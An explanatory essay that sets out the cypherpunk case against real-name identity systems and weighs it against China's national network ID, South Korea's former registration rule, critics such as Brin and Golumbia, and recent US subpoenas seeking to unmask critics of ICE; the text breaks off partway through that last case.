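# The cypherpunk critique of real-name systems and its relevance to AI-enabled mass surveillance

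## What a real-name system is, and from whom a name can be hidden

A real-name system ties an online account to a person's legal identity, whether or not other users can see the name. Governments adopt such systems to deter fraud, threats and illegal speech, and some companies adopt them because they think people behave better under their own names. In the early 1990s, a group of programmers and cryptographers who called themselves cypherpunks argued that a record of who said what invites surveillance and censorship. At the time, no government could hire enough people to read everyone's messages. AI systems can now do much of that reading, so the argument is worth revisiting.

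The cypherpunks were the subscribers to an email list that began in September 1992. Eric Hughes administered it, John Gilmore owned the machine that hosted it, and Timothy May wrote its very long FAQ, *The Cyphernomicon*. The three are usually credited as founders, although May said nobody ran the group. May (1994) put the membership at 500 to 700, including many students, programmers and libertarians, and wrote that members commonly preferred to protect privacy by technical rather than legal means. Names became an issue because May expected cryptography to let two strangers talk or trade over a network without either learning who the other was. A government would then be unable to threaten them because it could not find them.

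### The basic terms

Anonymity means that an observer cannot tell which member of a group did something. If a manager finds an unsigned complaint in the office suggestion box, its author is much better hidden in an office of four hundred people than in an office of four. The sociologist Gary Marx (1999) added in *What's in a Name?* that anonymity needs an audience. A hermit nobody is aware of is alone rather than anonymous. So a claim that someone is anonymous is incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

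A pseudonym is a lasting name or key that can earn a reputation without any tie to a legal identity. People can recognise and even admire a graffiti writer's tag, for example, without knowing who the writer is. Marx also separated pseudonyms that an intermediary can trace to a person from those that no intermediary normally can. A tip line gives callers who want a reward a number that its operators can connect to them if necessary. Some American states gave people a number when they came for an AIDS test, and they used it to get their results by phone without ever giving a name. Whoever holds a number usually has no way to check whether a file links it to them. Where such a file exists, "nickname" is a safer word than "pseudonym" for what other users see.

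Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether the same person did two things. If a shopper pays cash on Tuesday and again on Friday, the shop records two sales that it cannot connect. If the shopper uses a loyalty card both times, the shop can start to build a profile, even if the name on the card is false. Someone who builds a reputation under a pseudonym gives up some unlinkability on purpose, because a reputation consists of actions that other people can link.

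Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing data on whole populations without prior suspicion of each person. A camera network that reads the number plate of every car on a motorway does this, unlike police who follow one suspect's car. Mass surveillance does not need anyone's name when the data is collected. Legal name is one of seven kinds of identity knowledge on Marx's list. The others are location, two kinds of pseudonym, patterns of appearance or behaviour, social category, and proof of eligibility such as a ticket or a password. Marx noted in 1999 that people who post anonymously on a bulletin board can become known by the content and tone of what they write.

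Real-name systems take two forms, which public argument constantly confuses. A registration rule makes users prove their identity to a platform or the state, while a display rule makes them show their name to readers. Chinese phone service has registration without display. Under the *电话用户真实身份信息登记规定*, which China Justice Observer lists as in force since 1 September 2013, telecom operators must register the real identity of phone subscribers, but this does not show a caller's legal name to the person they call. A conference that asks people to write their names on badges but checks no documents has display without registration. The distinction also matters for the usual justifications, because the hope that people will be more polite when their neighbours can see who they are depends on display, while the hope that police can find someone who sends death threats depends on registration.

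### Readers, platform and state

A name can be hidden from other readers, from the platform, or from the state, and a system can protect against one of these while exposing the user to another. Readers include employers, former partners and people with a grudge. A platform may sell the user's data or lose it to thieves, and a state can prosecute the user.

The three are not independent, because a state can demand any information held by a platform under its authority but need not share its own with the platform. A user who wants to hide from the state therefore has to worry about the platform's files, whereas a user who only wants to hide from the platform could, in principle, get help from the state.

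A social network that shows legal names hides the user's name from nobody, including the police, who can read the page like everyone else. Facebook comes close to this, since it asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life. But if a network does not check documents at sign-up, mainly honest users will follow its naming rule. A user who gives a plausible false name may be better hidden from the state than someone who posts under a nickname in a country with strict registration.

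South Korea had strict registration from 2007 to 2012. Large websites had to verify who a user was before letting them post, though the user could then post under a nickname. The nickname gave decent protection from being recognised by colleagues but none from the government, because the site could connect it to a verified person and the authorities could ask the site who that was. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, having found little evidence that it reduced illegal posts.

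When someone opens an ordinary pseudonymous account with an email address, readers see the pseudonym. The platform has no legal name on file, but it has the email address, the network addresses from which the user connected, and the times. To identify the user, an investigator has to go from the platform to the email provider or the internet provider, and then to a subscriber record, and any of these may be abroad, out of date or missing. This is practical obscurity, protection that lasts only because identifying someone takes too much effort. It is easily lost if the platform asks for a phone number instead and the phone company has registered its subscribers, because an investigator can then get from the number to a name with a single request. China's phone rule therefore also worked as a real-name rule for services that ask for a phone number.

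| System | Other readers | Platform | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network with legal names | See the name | Holds the name the user gave | Reads it like anyone else |
| South Korea's rule, 2007–2012 | Saw a nickname | Could link it to a verified person | Could ask the platform |
| Pseudonymous account with an email address | See the pseudonym | Holds an email address and connection records | Must follow the records from company to company |
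| China's national network ID | Usually see a nickname | Normally gets only the result of a check | Holds the link itself |

### China's national network ID

The system in the last row is the strangest, because it hides the name from the platform and gives it to the police. China had real-name registration rules long before this system. According to *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), by the activist network Chinese Human Rights Defenders and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, in 2009 city governments began requiring internet companies to collect real names for bulletin boards, microblogs and online games. The national legislature extended this policy to the whole country in 2012, and the Cybersecurity Law wrote it into statute in 2017.

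As a result, identity details passed through one private company after another. Kai von Carnap, in *How Europe Should Deal with Competing National Digital ID Projects*, put the rate of breaches in China at around 1,800 accounts a minute, the worst in the world. The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, wrote in its explanatory note to the draft Measures that they were needed partly because platforms were using the real-name rule as a pretext to collect and keep more data than necessary. The ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened the draft to comment on 26 July 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration's Measures for Administration of National Network Identity Authentication Public Services*, the government adopted the final rules on 19 May 2025 and they took effect on 15 July.

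Enrolment takes a few minutes. *How to Apply for the National Network ID*, a guide for students from the China University of Petroleum (East China), gives the steps. The student downloads the app, confirms which identity document to use, and holds the identity card against the back of the phone, which reads the chip. The app then runs a live face scan and compares it with the photograph on the card. The student enters a phone number registered in their own name, types in the code sent by text message, and sets an eight-digit passcode. The chip must be read, so a student whose phone cannot read it has to borrow one that can.

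The system then issues a network number, which is a string of letters and digits with no readable identity information, and a network certificate, which carries the number. The legal newspaper *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao* (2025) compared the system to a state warehouse with a storeroom for each citizen's details, where the network number is the number on the door and the certificate is the key card. When a website has to verify a user, the user gives it the door number, and the warehouse checks the card and reports whether it is valid.

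Accounts of the system tend to overstate the legal limits on what a website may keep. Robert Lemos (2025), in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*, wrote that platforms cannot store a user's real identity, and the Tsinghua University professor Zheng Fang made a similar claim about shopping sites in *Yangcheng Evening News*, *What Are the Network Number and Network Certificate?* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security's *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025) restricts platforms less than that. Under Article 7, a platform may not demand readable identity details from a user who has passed the check, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise or the user agrees. Under Article 8, the state service returns only the result of the check if the platform has no need to retain identity documents. If a law does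 require the platform to have them, the service supplies the minimum, with the user's authorisation. A bank may therefore well still receive a customer's name, though a discussion forum normally should not.

The limits on the state have similar exceptions. Article 9 confines the service to information that authentication requires, and bars it from using the data for anything else unless the person separately consents or laws or regulations provide otherwise. Article 11 requires it to tell users what it does with their data, unless the law calls for confidentiality. Under Article 14, the police ministry and the internet regulator punish violations, so the ministry that runs the database also helps enforce the rules about it.

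Each check goes through the state service, so the service can record which website checked whom, and when. Zheng points out that each check can be used only once, so a thief gains nothing by copying it, but this does not stop the operator from linking one check to the next. It is hard to tell from outside whether the operator does so. Shane Yi, a researcher at Chinese Human Rights Defenders, told Lemos that the government had not explained how it built the system or what policies guard the data against misuse.

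Use of the ID is voluntary. Government departments must keep other lawful ways for people to verify themselves, and platforms must give equal service to users who choose those. But opting out does not make anyone anonymous, because people who decline the ID still have to satisfy the older real-name rules, typically by giving identity details to the platform. The ID may also not stay voluntary in practice. In *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification*, a report for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Huang (2025) relayed experts' worry that the voluntary principle would mean little once key industries expected the ID, along with complaints from users who had found the app was not optional.

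Enrollment has grown quickly from a small base. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* gave the ministry's figure at the time of approval as more than six million people. In July 2026 the ministry's cybersecurity bureau, in *One Year of the National Network Identity Authentication Measures* (2026), reported 40 million enrolled, 90 million downloads of the app, and 280 million checks across more than 530 apps and websites. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so about 3.6% of them had the ID. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 had warned that people who register give the government access to their entire digital trail. The checks average seven per enrolled person, which is far short of that, though a login service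 can grow quickly once people stop noticing it.

The places that accept it are a better guide to its future use. WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin offer one-click login with it, the six big state-owned banks have connected to it, and 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention it, eight of them issued in its first year. *Legal Daily* (2026), reporting on the Measures' first year, added that sign-up systems for civil-service examinations were connecting to it and that the National Museum had used it against ticket touts.

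Defenders of the ID mainly argue that it hides users' names from platforms, which is what the ministry's slogan, "real name, not displayed", means here. Lin Wei, the president of a law university in Chongqing, claimed that the 67 sites and apps that had adopted the ID were collecting 89% less personal information. Lemos traced the figure to an article that the ministry reportedly published, so it deserves some caution. Some reduction is believable, though, since a site that receives only a yes or no holds less data that a breach could expose. *Legal Daily* even described tourist sites where visitors buy tickets and enter "anonymously". These visitors are anonymous to the ticket office, but the state can still connect the credential to an identity card and a face.

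Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, told Lemos that "they're just switching the holder of data", which is probably the fairest short description. Schaefer thinks that officials and many citizens sincerely see the government as their protector against hackers and marketers, and that the government doesn't count itself among the threats.

Critics see that omission as the entire problem. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, in *China's New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025), called anonymity fundamental to freedom of opinion and expression. Xiao Qiang, who studies internet freedom at Berkeley, told RNZ (2025) that the ID was a unified system "capable of real-time monitoring and blocking of users". More specifically, critics fear that if every site relied on the certificate, the authorities could shut a person out of all of them by cancelling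 it, whereas a user banned from Weibo can now go to another site. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19 compared this to the health codes of the Covid years, which could restrict where a person went. The argument is sound, but it depends on the other ways of logging in disappearing, and the Measures currently require platforms to keep them equal. How much weight to put on that requirement depends partly on how far one trusts the government, and its conduct during the consultation does not help the defenders' case. The ministry counted more than 17,000 comments on the draft. Meanwhile, Weibo suspended the account of a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised it, permanently suspended a philosophy professor's, and blocked searches for "national Internet ID".

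The government has since gone further. On 13 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and ten other bodies issued provisions on a "distributed digital identity", which take effect on 1 March 2027. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* (2026), applicants are verified through the network ID or another government channel and receive a new identifier on a blockchain, a shared record whose entries are extremely difficult to erase. An operator authorised by the regulator runs the blockchain. Use is again voluntary, but the provisions encourage agencies and companies to link the identifier to tax, transport, customs, digital currency and platform logins. The identifiers are meant to be permanent. Someone who used the same one to pay tax, take a train and log in to a forum would have little unlinkability left against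 the state, even if the railway and the forum never learned their name.

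## The cypherpunk argument against demanding names

The cypherpunks worried about this kind of linking when few people had an internet connection. In a post to the list, May wrote that spreading a person's details over several identity documents protected nobody, because credit agencies could match the records by name, address, phone number or social security number, any of which led to the same dossier. In 1985 David Chaum, the cryptographer whose inventions the list hoped to turn into working software, had warned of a "dossier society", where computers infer people's habits, movements and associations from ordinary purchases. Rogaway (2015) quotes the warning in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*.

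Nobody on the list wrote the case against demanding names as a formal argument. The main texts are Hughes's manifesto of March 1993, which is about a page long, May's *Cyphernomicon* and list posts, and several essays by Hal Finney, a programmer who helped to build the list's remailers (servers that forward email after removing the sender's details). Taken together, they support an argument with five premises:

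1. Demanding a person's identity creates a record that connects what they did with who they are.
2. Sooner or later somebody uses such records against the people in them, whatever the collector promised.
3. People who know this hold back lawful speech and other lawful activity.
4. With pseudonyms and cryptography, people can speak and trade without anyone connecting their actions to them.
5. Others can hold a person to account without knowing that person's legal name.

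Cypherpunks conclude that people should not generally have to give a legal name to speak or trade. The claims about records and self-censorship describe the harm of demanding names. The claim about cryptography matters because, without cryptography, observers could identify people who gave no name, and much of that harm would occur anyway. Most supporters of real-name rules disagree with the claim about accountability. They can accept that records are dangerous and still think they are less dangerous than fraud and threats, unless there is another way to deal with fraud and threats.

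### Privacy as a choice about what to reveal

In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He distinguished a private matter, which a person does not want the whole world to know, from a secret, which they want nobody to know. A woman who tells her doctor and her sister that she is pregnant, but not her employer, has privacy without secrecy. By this definition, she loses that privacy if the clinic's booking system copies her appointments to her employer, even if the employer never opens the file, because she no longer decides who can find out.

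The argument for anonymity starts from free speech. When two people deal with each other, both remember it and either can talk about it. A law could forbid that, but Hughes rejected such laws because he thought free speech even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. When many people talk in one forum, they can also pool what they know about someone. Since such talk may not be banned, the only protection left is to limit what each party learns to what the transaction requires. A newsagent who takes cash for a magazine does not need the buyer's name. An email provider needs to know how to deliver a message and what the customer owes, but not what the message says.

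A transaction that reveals identity by design defeats this kind of privacy. Someone who pays cash can still choose to give a name, for instance to reserve next month's issue, but a payment system that sends the name with every purchase removes that choice. Hughes wanted digital signatures alongside anonymous systems, because people who are anonymous by default need a reliable way to prove who they are when they want to, so he did not object to names as such. The same reasoning applies to South Korea's rule for forums, which let users choose what to reveal to other readers but not what to reveal to the site.

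The free-speech step is too broad, since it would also strike down the rules that stop doctors from discussing their patients, which most democracies keep without much harm to public debate. A weaker form of the argument survives, because a law against disclosure has to catch whoever discloses, whereas someone who never learned the name has nothing to disclose. Hughes also chose easy cases. The manifesto claims that identity is irrelevant in most transactions, and a magazine sale is clearly one of those, but a mortgage lender has better reasons to ask for a name.

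### What becomes of the records

In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash* (1993), Finney argued against the standard proposal for regulating records, which would bar people from using information for any purpose other than the one for which they collected it. He thought the rule would fail because data is so easy to copy and reuse that the government could hardly enforce it, and because governments tend to exempt themselves. The American tax authority, for example, was already matching databases to find tax evaders and was unlikely to stop. He also objected on principle to restricting what private individuals do with information.

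In *The Value of Anonymity* (1995), Finney added that such a law would be overwhelmed by exceptions. He imagined a rule that let a business keep a caller's name for six months, provided that it supplied standard form 11832 for getting off the list and, if it had more than 100 employees, processed the form within five working days. He admitted that Europe already seemed to have such laws and that most internet civil-liberties campaigners wanted them.

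He was probably too pessimistic about enforcement. The European Union has since backed the purpose rule with fines large enough that companies take it seriously. His point about governments exempting themselves has held up better. For instance, the purpose limit in China's network ID rules does not apply when another law or regulation provides otherwise.

Hughes made the same point more bluntly, writing that companies and governments benefit from speaking about people, so people should expect them to do it. Both writers' premise requires only that misuse of a record be likely enough for a sensible person to take into account. The risk grows the longer the record lasts, since the people who made the promise may sell the company or lose an election.

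The manifestos are least helpful on whether people actually hold back what they say or do. Chaum's 1985 paper, as Rogaway quotes it, has the clearest statement of the problem. Uncertainty about whether data will stay secure can have a "chilling effect" and make people change their observable behaviour. If so, a government can silence people without looking at their data. May's *Anonymity* (1996), a repost of part of the *Cyphernomicon*, relies instead on Talley v. California (1960), in which the US Supreme Court observed that persecuted groups had at times been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". May also valued anonymity as a way to escape one's past, as the Western frontier and the French Foreign Legion had once allowed.

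These are examples and legal reasoning, and nobody on the list measured how many people stay silent or about what. It also matters who stays silent. The list member Finney was answering in 1995 wrote that if anonymity helped only whistleblowers and abuse victims, its benefits would probably not outweigh its drawbacks. On that view, opponents of demanding names have to show that ordinary people hold back too, which is much harder to prove.

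### How pseudonyms were supposed to work

May and Finney were confident that cryptography could protect speakers because Chaum and others had already published most of the methods. Finney described them in layers. The lowest layer is public-key cryptography, in which a user creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it.

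Encryption hides the content of a message but not who is writing to whom. Chaum designed the mix, a forwarding server, to hide that too. In effect, the sender seals a letter inside a second envelope addressed to the mix, which opens the outer envelope and forwards the inner one without the sender's details. A careful sender uses several mixes in a row, so that only the first can identify the sender and only the last can identify the recipient. Finney wrote that the sender stays hidden as long as one mix in the chain is honest. Rogaway explains that each mix in Chaum's design also collects a batch of messages and sends them out in a different order, so that someone watching the network cannot match incoming messages with outgoing ones.

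A pseudonym in this scheme is a pair of keys. The author signs each post with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the same person wrote them all. Readers can decide whether to trust or ignore the pseudonym based on its record. May often took unsigned messages less seriously, but thought that two list members known only as Black Unicorn and Pr0duct Cypher had earned reputations that made them well worth answering.

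The last layer was money. A bank can issue digital notes by signing them, but if it records each note's serial number, it can link the customer who withdrew a note to the shop that deposits it. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, a digital signature that the signer makes on a message it cannot see. The bank signs a note without learning its final serial number. When the shop deposits the note, the bank can confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has already spent it, but cannot tell who withdrew it.

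The mathematics was sound, but this part of the argument has had trouble in practice. Signed posts can still be linked to one another, and remailers don't disguise a person's writing style. Hughes wrote that nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system, but the servers had owners. By 1994, according to the *Cyphernomicon*, several remailer operators had closed because they were tired of dealing with abuse or because someone ordered them to. Karl Kleinpaste, a pioneer of the software, had lost two anonymous servers to legal difficulties and no longer trusted people with them. There was plenty of demand, since one Finnish service had more than 100,000 users and carried 6,000 messages a day, but it is harder to find people willing to answer complaints about the software than to copy it.

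Hughes seems to have seen part of this. At the end of the manifesto, he admits that privacy extends only as far as other people cooperate. This is true of any system that hides people in a crowd, such as a mix, which hides its users badly if there are only four of them.

### A name is one credential among many

A credential is anything that shows its holder is entitled to something. May (1996), in *Identity is Just Another Credential*, argued that a legal name is only one credential, and usually not an important one. A theatre checks for a ticket, and a health club checks for a membership card. He had almost never needed to verify the physical identity of anyone he dealt with, and almost nobody asked him to prove he was Tim May.

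May's best example is a bar, which needs to know that a customer is old enough but not who the customer is. An ordinary identity card reveals both. In *Identity, Persistence, Anonymity, and Accountability*, May (1997) foresaw that scanning these cards would create a computer record of every bar a person visited, and he wanted a way to prove age alone. Chaum had already described credentials that would allow this. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a recent introduction to the subject, compares these credentials to the unmarked wristband that a club gives out after checking identity at the door, so that the bartender sees only the wristband.

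May did not think bars should check ages. Elsewhere in the *Cyphernomicon* he called this his "radical view" and left the matter to parents. His bar example shows how little a check has to reveal. A reader can accept this and still support age checks.

May also used the example of a car park, which can either sell stickers for cash or record number plates and send bills. A driver could cheat the owner by passing a sticker on to somebody else, but according to the *Cyphernomicon* this rarely happens because stickers are too cheap to be worth the trouble. This is a good argument for tolerating small frauds to avoid keeping records, but it gets weaker as the stakes rise and would be a poor basis for running an election.

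His second claim was that nobody can demand a name, only negotiate for it. If Alice wants to know Bob's name before she deals with him, she may ask, and he may refuse and leave. In 1997 May noted that the electronics chain Radio Shack routinely asked customers for names and addresses but gladly sold to those who refused. He accepted that the state may require people to identify themselves in some cases, such as when applying for a passport, appearing in court and perhaps driving on public roads.

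This principle gives limited protection because it lets a company require whatever it likes. In the *Cyphernomicon*, May saw no moral reason for outsiders to insist that people show identification, or to forbid anyone from asking for it. His argument from contract therefore counts against state registration rules but not against Facebook's real-name policy. Hughes's argument applies to both, since a record is equally dangerous whoever demanded it. The right to walk away also gives little protection to someone whose customers, friends or colleagues are all on one platform.

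#### Accountability without a name

The most common defence of real names is that people behave better when others can hold them responsible. May answered it with a chart that plotted identity against accountability, each from 0 to 1. He filled it with counterexamples to many people's assumption that the two always rise together.

| Case on the chart | Is the person's identity known? | Can others hold them to account? |
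|---|---|---|
| Cash | No | Yes, because payment settles at once |
| Deposit or escrow | Poorly or not at all | Yes, because the money is already committed |
| Signed pseudonym | Sometimes | To some extent, depending on jurisdiction and other factors |
| Marc Rich, a wanted trader living in Switzerland | Yes | Barely (May gave him 0.1) |
| Unsigned anonymous message | No | No |

Knowing a name did not help hold Marc Rich accountable, and it does not help against people too poor to be worth suing. Conversely, a hotel that takes a large deposit hardly needs to know who its guest is. May concluded that neither "accountability requires identity" nor "anonymity is a basic right" was a helpful place to start.

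The chart works well for trade, where both sides can put a price on the likely harm beforehand and hold money to cover it. It is harder to apply to speech, because people who send death threats do not leave a deposit first. Finney, in *Why Remailers II* (1993), thought reputation could work instead. He pointed out that people can stand behind all kinds of idiotic ideas under their own names, so names alone do not improve discussion. Filters that let through only posters with a good reputation would keep out nuisances, whether or not they used pseudonyms. This protects the reader quite well, but it does not help a third person whose address or medical history a nuisance has posted, because anyone not using the filter can still see it.

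May himself listed the downsides of anonymity, including libel, unpaid debts, bribery, murder and the loss of any accountability that depends on tracking people down. Relying on reputation also means assuming that one person cannot easily pass for fifty, and in 1993 members of the cypherpunk mailing list quarrelled over someone who was posting there under many names. May still called rigged votes on Usenet, an online discussion network, a "mighty trivial" reason for credentials proving that someone is a person, although Finney wrote about how such a credential might work.

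### Civil liberties and crypto anarchy

The arguments so far are compatible with an ordinary democratic state, since a person can oppose forums collecting legal names and still think everyone should pay their taxes. May wanted more. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in the late 1980s, he predicted that people would make contracts over networks without ever learning each other's "True Name", and that this would transform the state's ability to regulate and tax. He conceded that foreign agents and criminals would use the same networks, that people would trade national secrets and stolen goods, and that there might even be markets for assassination, but he thought none of this would stop the change.

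The *Cyphernomicon* gives the reasoning behind the prediction. If the parties to a deal can't be found by each other or by anyone else, nobody can threaten them with force, so every transaction has to be voluntary. May expected a market order to replace the state, and called it crypto anarchy. He counted avoiding taxes and bypassing laws among the mailing list's core values, while noting that not everyone would agree.

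In a note introducing the manifesto, May himself wrote that many members were just interested in privacy and that others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations. Finney, in *Why Remailers I* (1992), described the goal as a balance of power between individuals and organisations, with each protected against fraud by the other. In 1995 Finney advised a fellow member to argue in plain privacy terms, because readers who heard talk of distrusting government would think of tax evasion and conclude that their own taxes would go up. He thought the member's arguments were good, but he could see that the case for privacy did not depend on distrust of government.

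Several claims about real names depend on accepting crypto anarchy. One is that banks should not have to know their customers, which would deprive the state of records it needs to collect tax and trace stolen money. Another is that private contracts and arbitration can replace courts, so that nobody needs to find a defendant. A third is that real-name rules are pointless because governments cannot enforce them. The civil-liberties case does not depend on these claims and supports narrower ones, for example that a forum should accept a pseudonym, that a site which must check age should learn only the age, and that a government should have to justify each demand for a name.

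May's prediction that there would be no middle ground between surveillance and freedom has not held up well either. Popular messaging apps now encrypt conversations by default, yet governments still collect taxes. China has also shown that a determined state can make registration routine for a billion people, even if some evade it.

The arguments can be separated, but they apply to the same tools. Remailers have no way to distinguish dissidents from blackmailers, so anyone who wants dissidents to have them must accept that blackmailers will use them too. May openly accepted this, putting free speech and privacy first even if some criminals escape. People who make the civil-liberties case sometimes leave out this consequence, which is a mistake, because it is the first thing their opponents will raise.

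### Would mutual openness protect people better?

The science-fiction writer David Brin agreed with the cypherpunks that surveillance threatened freedom but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998), describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamppost. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those in police headquarters, and an officer arresting a shoplifter is careful because strangers may be watching.

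Brin thought these were the only options, since cameras and databases were coming whatever the law said. He considered hiding a losing strategy because the rich, the police and a skilled elite would always be better at hiding and at finding what others hid. Encryption does not help someone whose keyboard is filmed by a wasp-sized camera on the ceiling. Diners in a restaurant mostly avoid staring at one another, he pointed out, because they would be caught. If the owner put up paper screens for privacy, a nosy customer could poke a hole in one and stare without embarrassment. In Brin's view, privacy depends on being able to see who is looking, and anonymity prevents that.

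Brin had already argued about this with Finney, who understood him to be offering a choice between privacy and freedom. In *Brin on Privacy*, Brin (1996) called that a total misunderstanding and replied that privacy is a benefit of freedom, and that freedom rests on accountability. He would rather give ordinary people "light sabers" and make the powerful walk around in their underwear than give everyone masks. He also complained that no cypherpunk had ever admitted that mutual transparency was a possible solution.

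In reply, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that information is worth more to someone who already has power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a file or add the driver to a watch list. The driver who learns the officer's name can do nothing comparable, so exchanging names leaves them less equal than before.

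Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) answered that secrets, too, are worth most to the powerful. It argued that citizens can make up the difference in power by pooling their efforts in campaigning organisations, and asked who would decide which people count as the dangerous elite who must be open while others stay private. That is a good question, since Schneier wanted openness for officials and privacy for the public, as did many cypherpunks according to Rogaway. But it has reasonable answers, because most people can tell a police ministry from a person with a blog.

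The more serious difficulty is getting to Brin's second city. Perry Metzger, another participant in the debate, refused to support such a society until every American could watch what went on inside Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. In his reply, *An Essay on Freedom, Anonymity*, Finney (1998) feared that arguments for transparency would get the monitoring installed but not applied to the powerful, which would produce Brin's first city. China's network ID fits this worry closely, since the police ministry can watch the people who use it but they cannot watch the ministry.

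Brin is right that openness about officials is valuable, as people who film the police have shown many times. But it is a poor substitute for being able to withhold one's name, because a critic who learns which official looked her up has still been found. Brin leaves some room for this, since he grants in the contents list of *The Transparent Society* that encryption and anonymity will keep some uses and that transparency will sometimes fail to deliver accountability.

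### Did the movement trust code too much?

Critics on the left object to the cypherpunks' politics more than to their cryptography. David Golumbia, a literary scholar who died in 2023, made the most sweeping case in his book *Cyberlibertarianism*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he used the word for the view that elected governments cannot or should not supervise digital technology, and argued that talk of "digital rights" often helps businesses avoid regulation. He criticised the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaigning group that Gilmore co-founded, for attacking regulation as government surveillance while keeping quiet about private companies. *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a review in Logos, describes his wider charge that this outlook takes away a democracy's power to decide which technologies it wants. Another review, *The Uses of Disorder* (Galloway, 2024), places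 this outlook within the 1990s faith that people and machines could organise themselves without law.

This is a fair description of May, and he would hardly have minded it. It also identifies a real gap in the case against regulating data. Hughes and Finney treated the weakness of privacy law as fixed, when it partly reflects how hard people push for such laws. Software that users must find and install themselves protects the people who bother, and they are rarely the most vulnerable. The examples in Hughes's manifesto are somebody buying a magazine and somebody paying for email, not dissidents.

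But the charge that the movement served business does not fit everything its members wrote. Hughes said that nobody should expect governments or corporations to protect privacy. Finney complained that people were at the mercy of credit agencies and large companies. A shop that accepts Chaum's digital cash also learns less about its customers than one that takes cards. The premises about records do not require hostility to law, either. A law requiring websites to accept an age credential without a name would probably do more for Chaum's idea than thirty years of volunteer programming have.

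Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, is a friendlier critic. He once thought that the cypherpunks promised far too much, but changed his mind because the best of them understood insecure computers and careless users better than he did. He mainly criticizes academic cryptographers, who in his view stripped the politics out of their subject. But he warns that cypherpunks sometimes seem to assume that cryptography helps ordinary people, when whom it helps depends on who holds the keys. If a film company streams an encrypted film to a device that hides the key from the device's owner, the encryption empowers the company. In identity-based encryption, a scheme that lets an email address serve as a public key, a central authority issues everyone's secret keys and could read everything. Rogaway still thinks that conventional encryption tends to favour ordinary people,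 because it is cheap and easy to share.

China's network ID lets people use a website without showing it their name, much as May wanted at the bar, but the police can still link the ID to its holder. Chaum designed his credentials so that even the issuer could not link them to a person when they were used.

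## How identity records are used against speakers

Cypherpunks claim that sooner or later somebody uses identity records against the people in them. The United States is a hard test of this claim because it has no general real-name law, its courts protect anonymous speech, and most of its big platforms let people post under a nickname. Yet since early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has been asking technology companies to identify people who criticise or track agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants.

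Frenkel and Isaac reported in *The New York Times* in February 2026 that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord had received hundreds of these requests in recent months. Officials told the reporters that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some.

### Administrative subpoenas

DHS mostly used administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency issues without asking a judge. Agencies use them for routine work, and the Civil Liberties Defense Center, an Oregon legal group that represents activists, gives the example of the tax authority demanding documents for an investigation. Former officials and outside experts estimate that DHS issues thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of these subpoenas a year, and that mid-level officials often approve them quickly, according to a *Washington Post* report that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. Technology company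 employees told Frenkel and Isaac that before 2025 DHS had rarely used the subpoenas to identify social media users, and had done so mainly in investigations of serious crimes such as child trafficking.

A company can refuse these subpoenas because they are not self-enforcing, and DHS must then ask a court to compel it, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) notes in *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them*. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026) found that platforms may warn users and typically leave them to fight alone. Warned users usually have 10 to 14 days to find a lawyer and file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel the subpoena. The ACLU's *When the Government Demands Info About Your Online Accounts* (2026) advises them to tell the company immediately, since otherwise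 it may hand over the data when the deadline passes. If the company gives no warning, normally nobody objects and no judge reviews the demand.

Many of the subpoenas cited section 1509 of the Tariff Act of 1930. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which Gilmore co-founded, this section lets officials demand records to work out what somebody owes on imported goods. One Reddit user had to swear to a court that neither they nor their account imported anything. The Intercept's *A Redditor Criticized ICE* (2026) reports that DHS's own inspector general had reprimanded immigration officials in 2017 for using the same law to unmask a critic. EFF wrote that no court had upheld this use of the customs law. Other subpoenas cited an immigration statute. David Greene, an EFF lawyer, told The Intercept (2025) that it was "a stretch, at best" to use that statute to find someone who had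 posted about an agent.

### The Montco Community Watch accounts

In June 2025, an anonymous organiser began posting on Facebook and Instagram as Montco Community Watch. The accounts told roughly 10,000 followers, in English and Spanish, where people had seen ICE agents in Montgomery County, outside Philadelphia, sometimes naming the street.

On 11 September DHS used two summonses under the customs law to demand identifying details from Meta, such as a name, email address and post code, and the network addresses from which anyone had logged in. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, the summonses did not mention a crime or a customs violation. Meta told the organiser on 3 October and said it would answer the request unless it received a copy of a court challenge within ten days.

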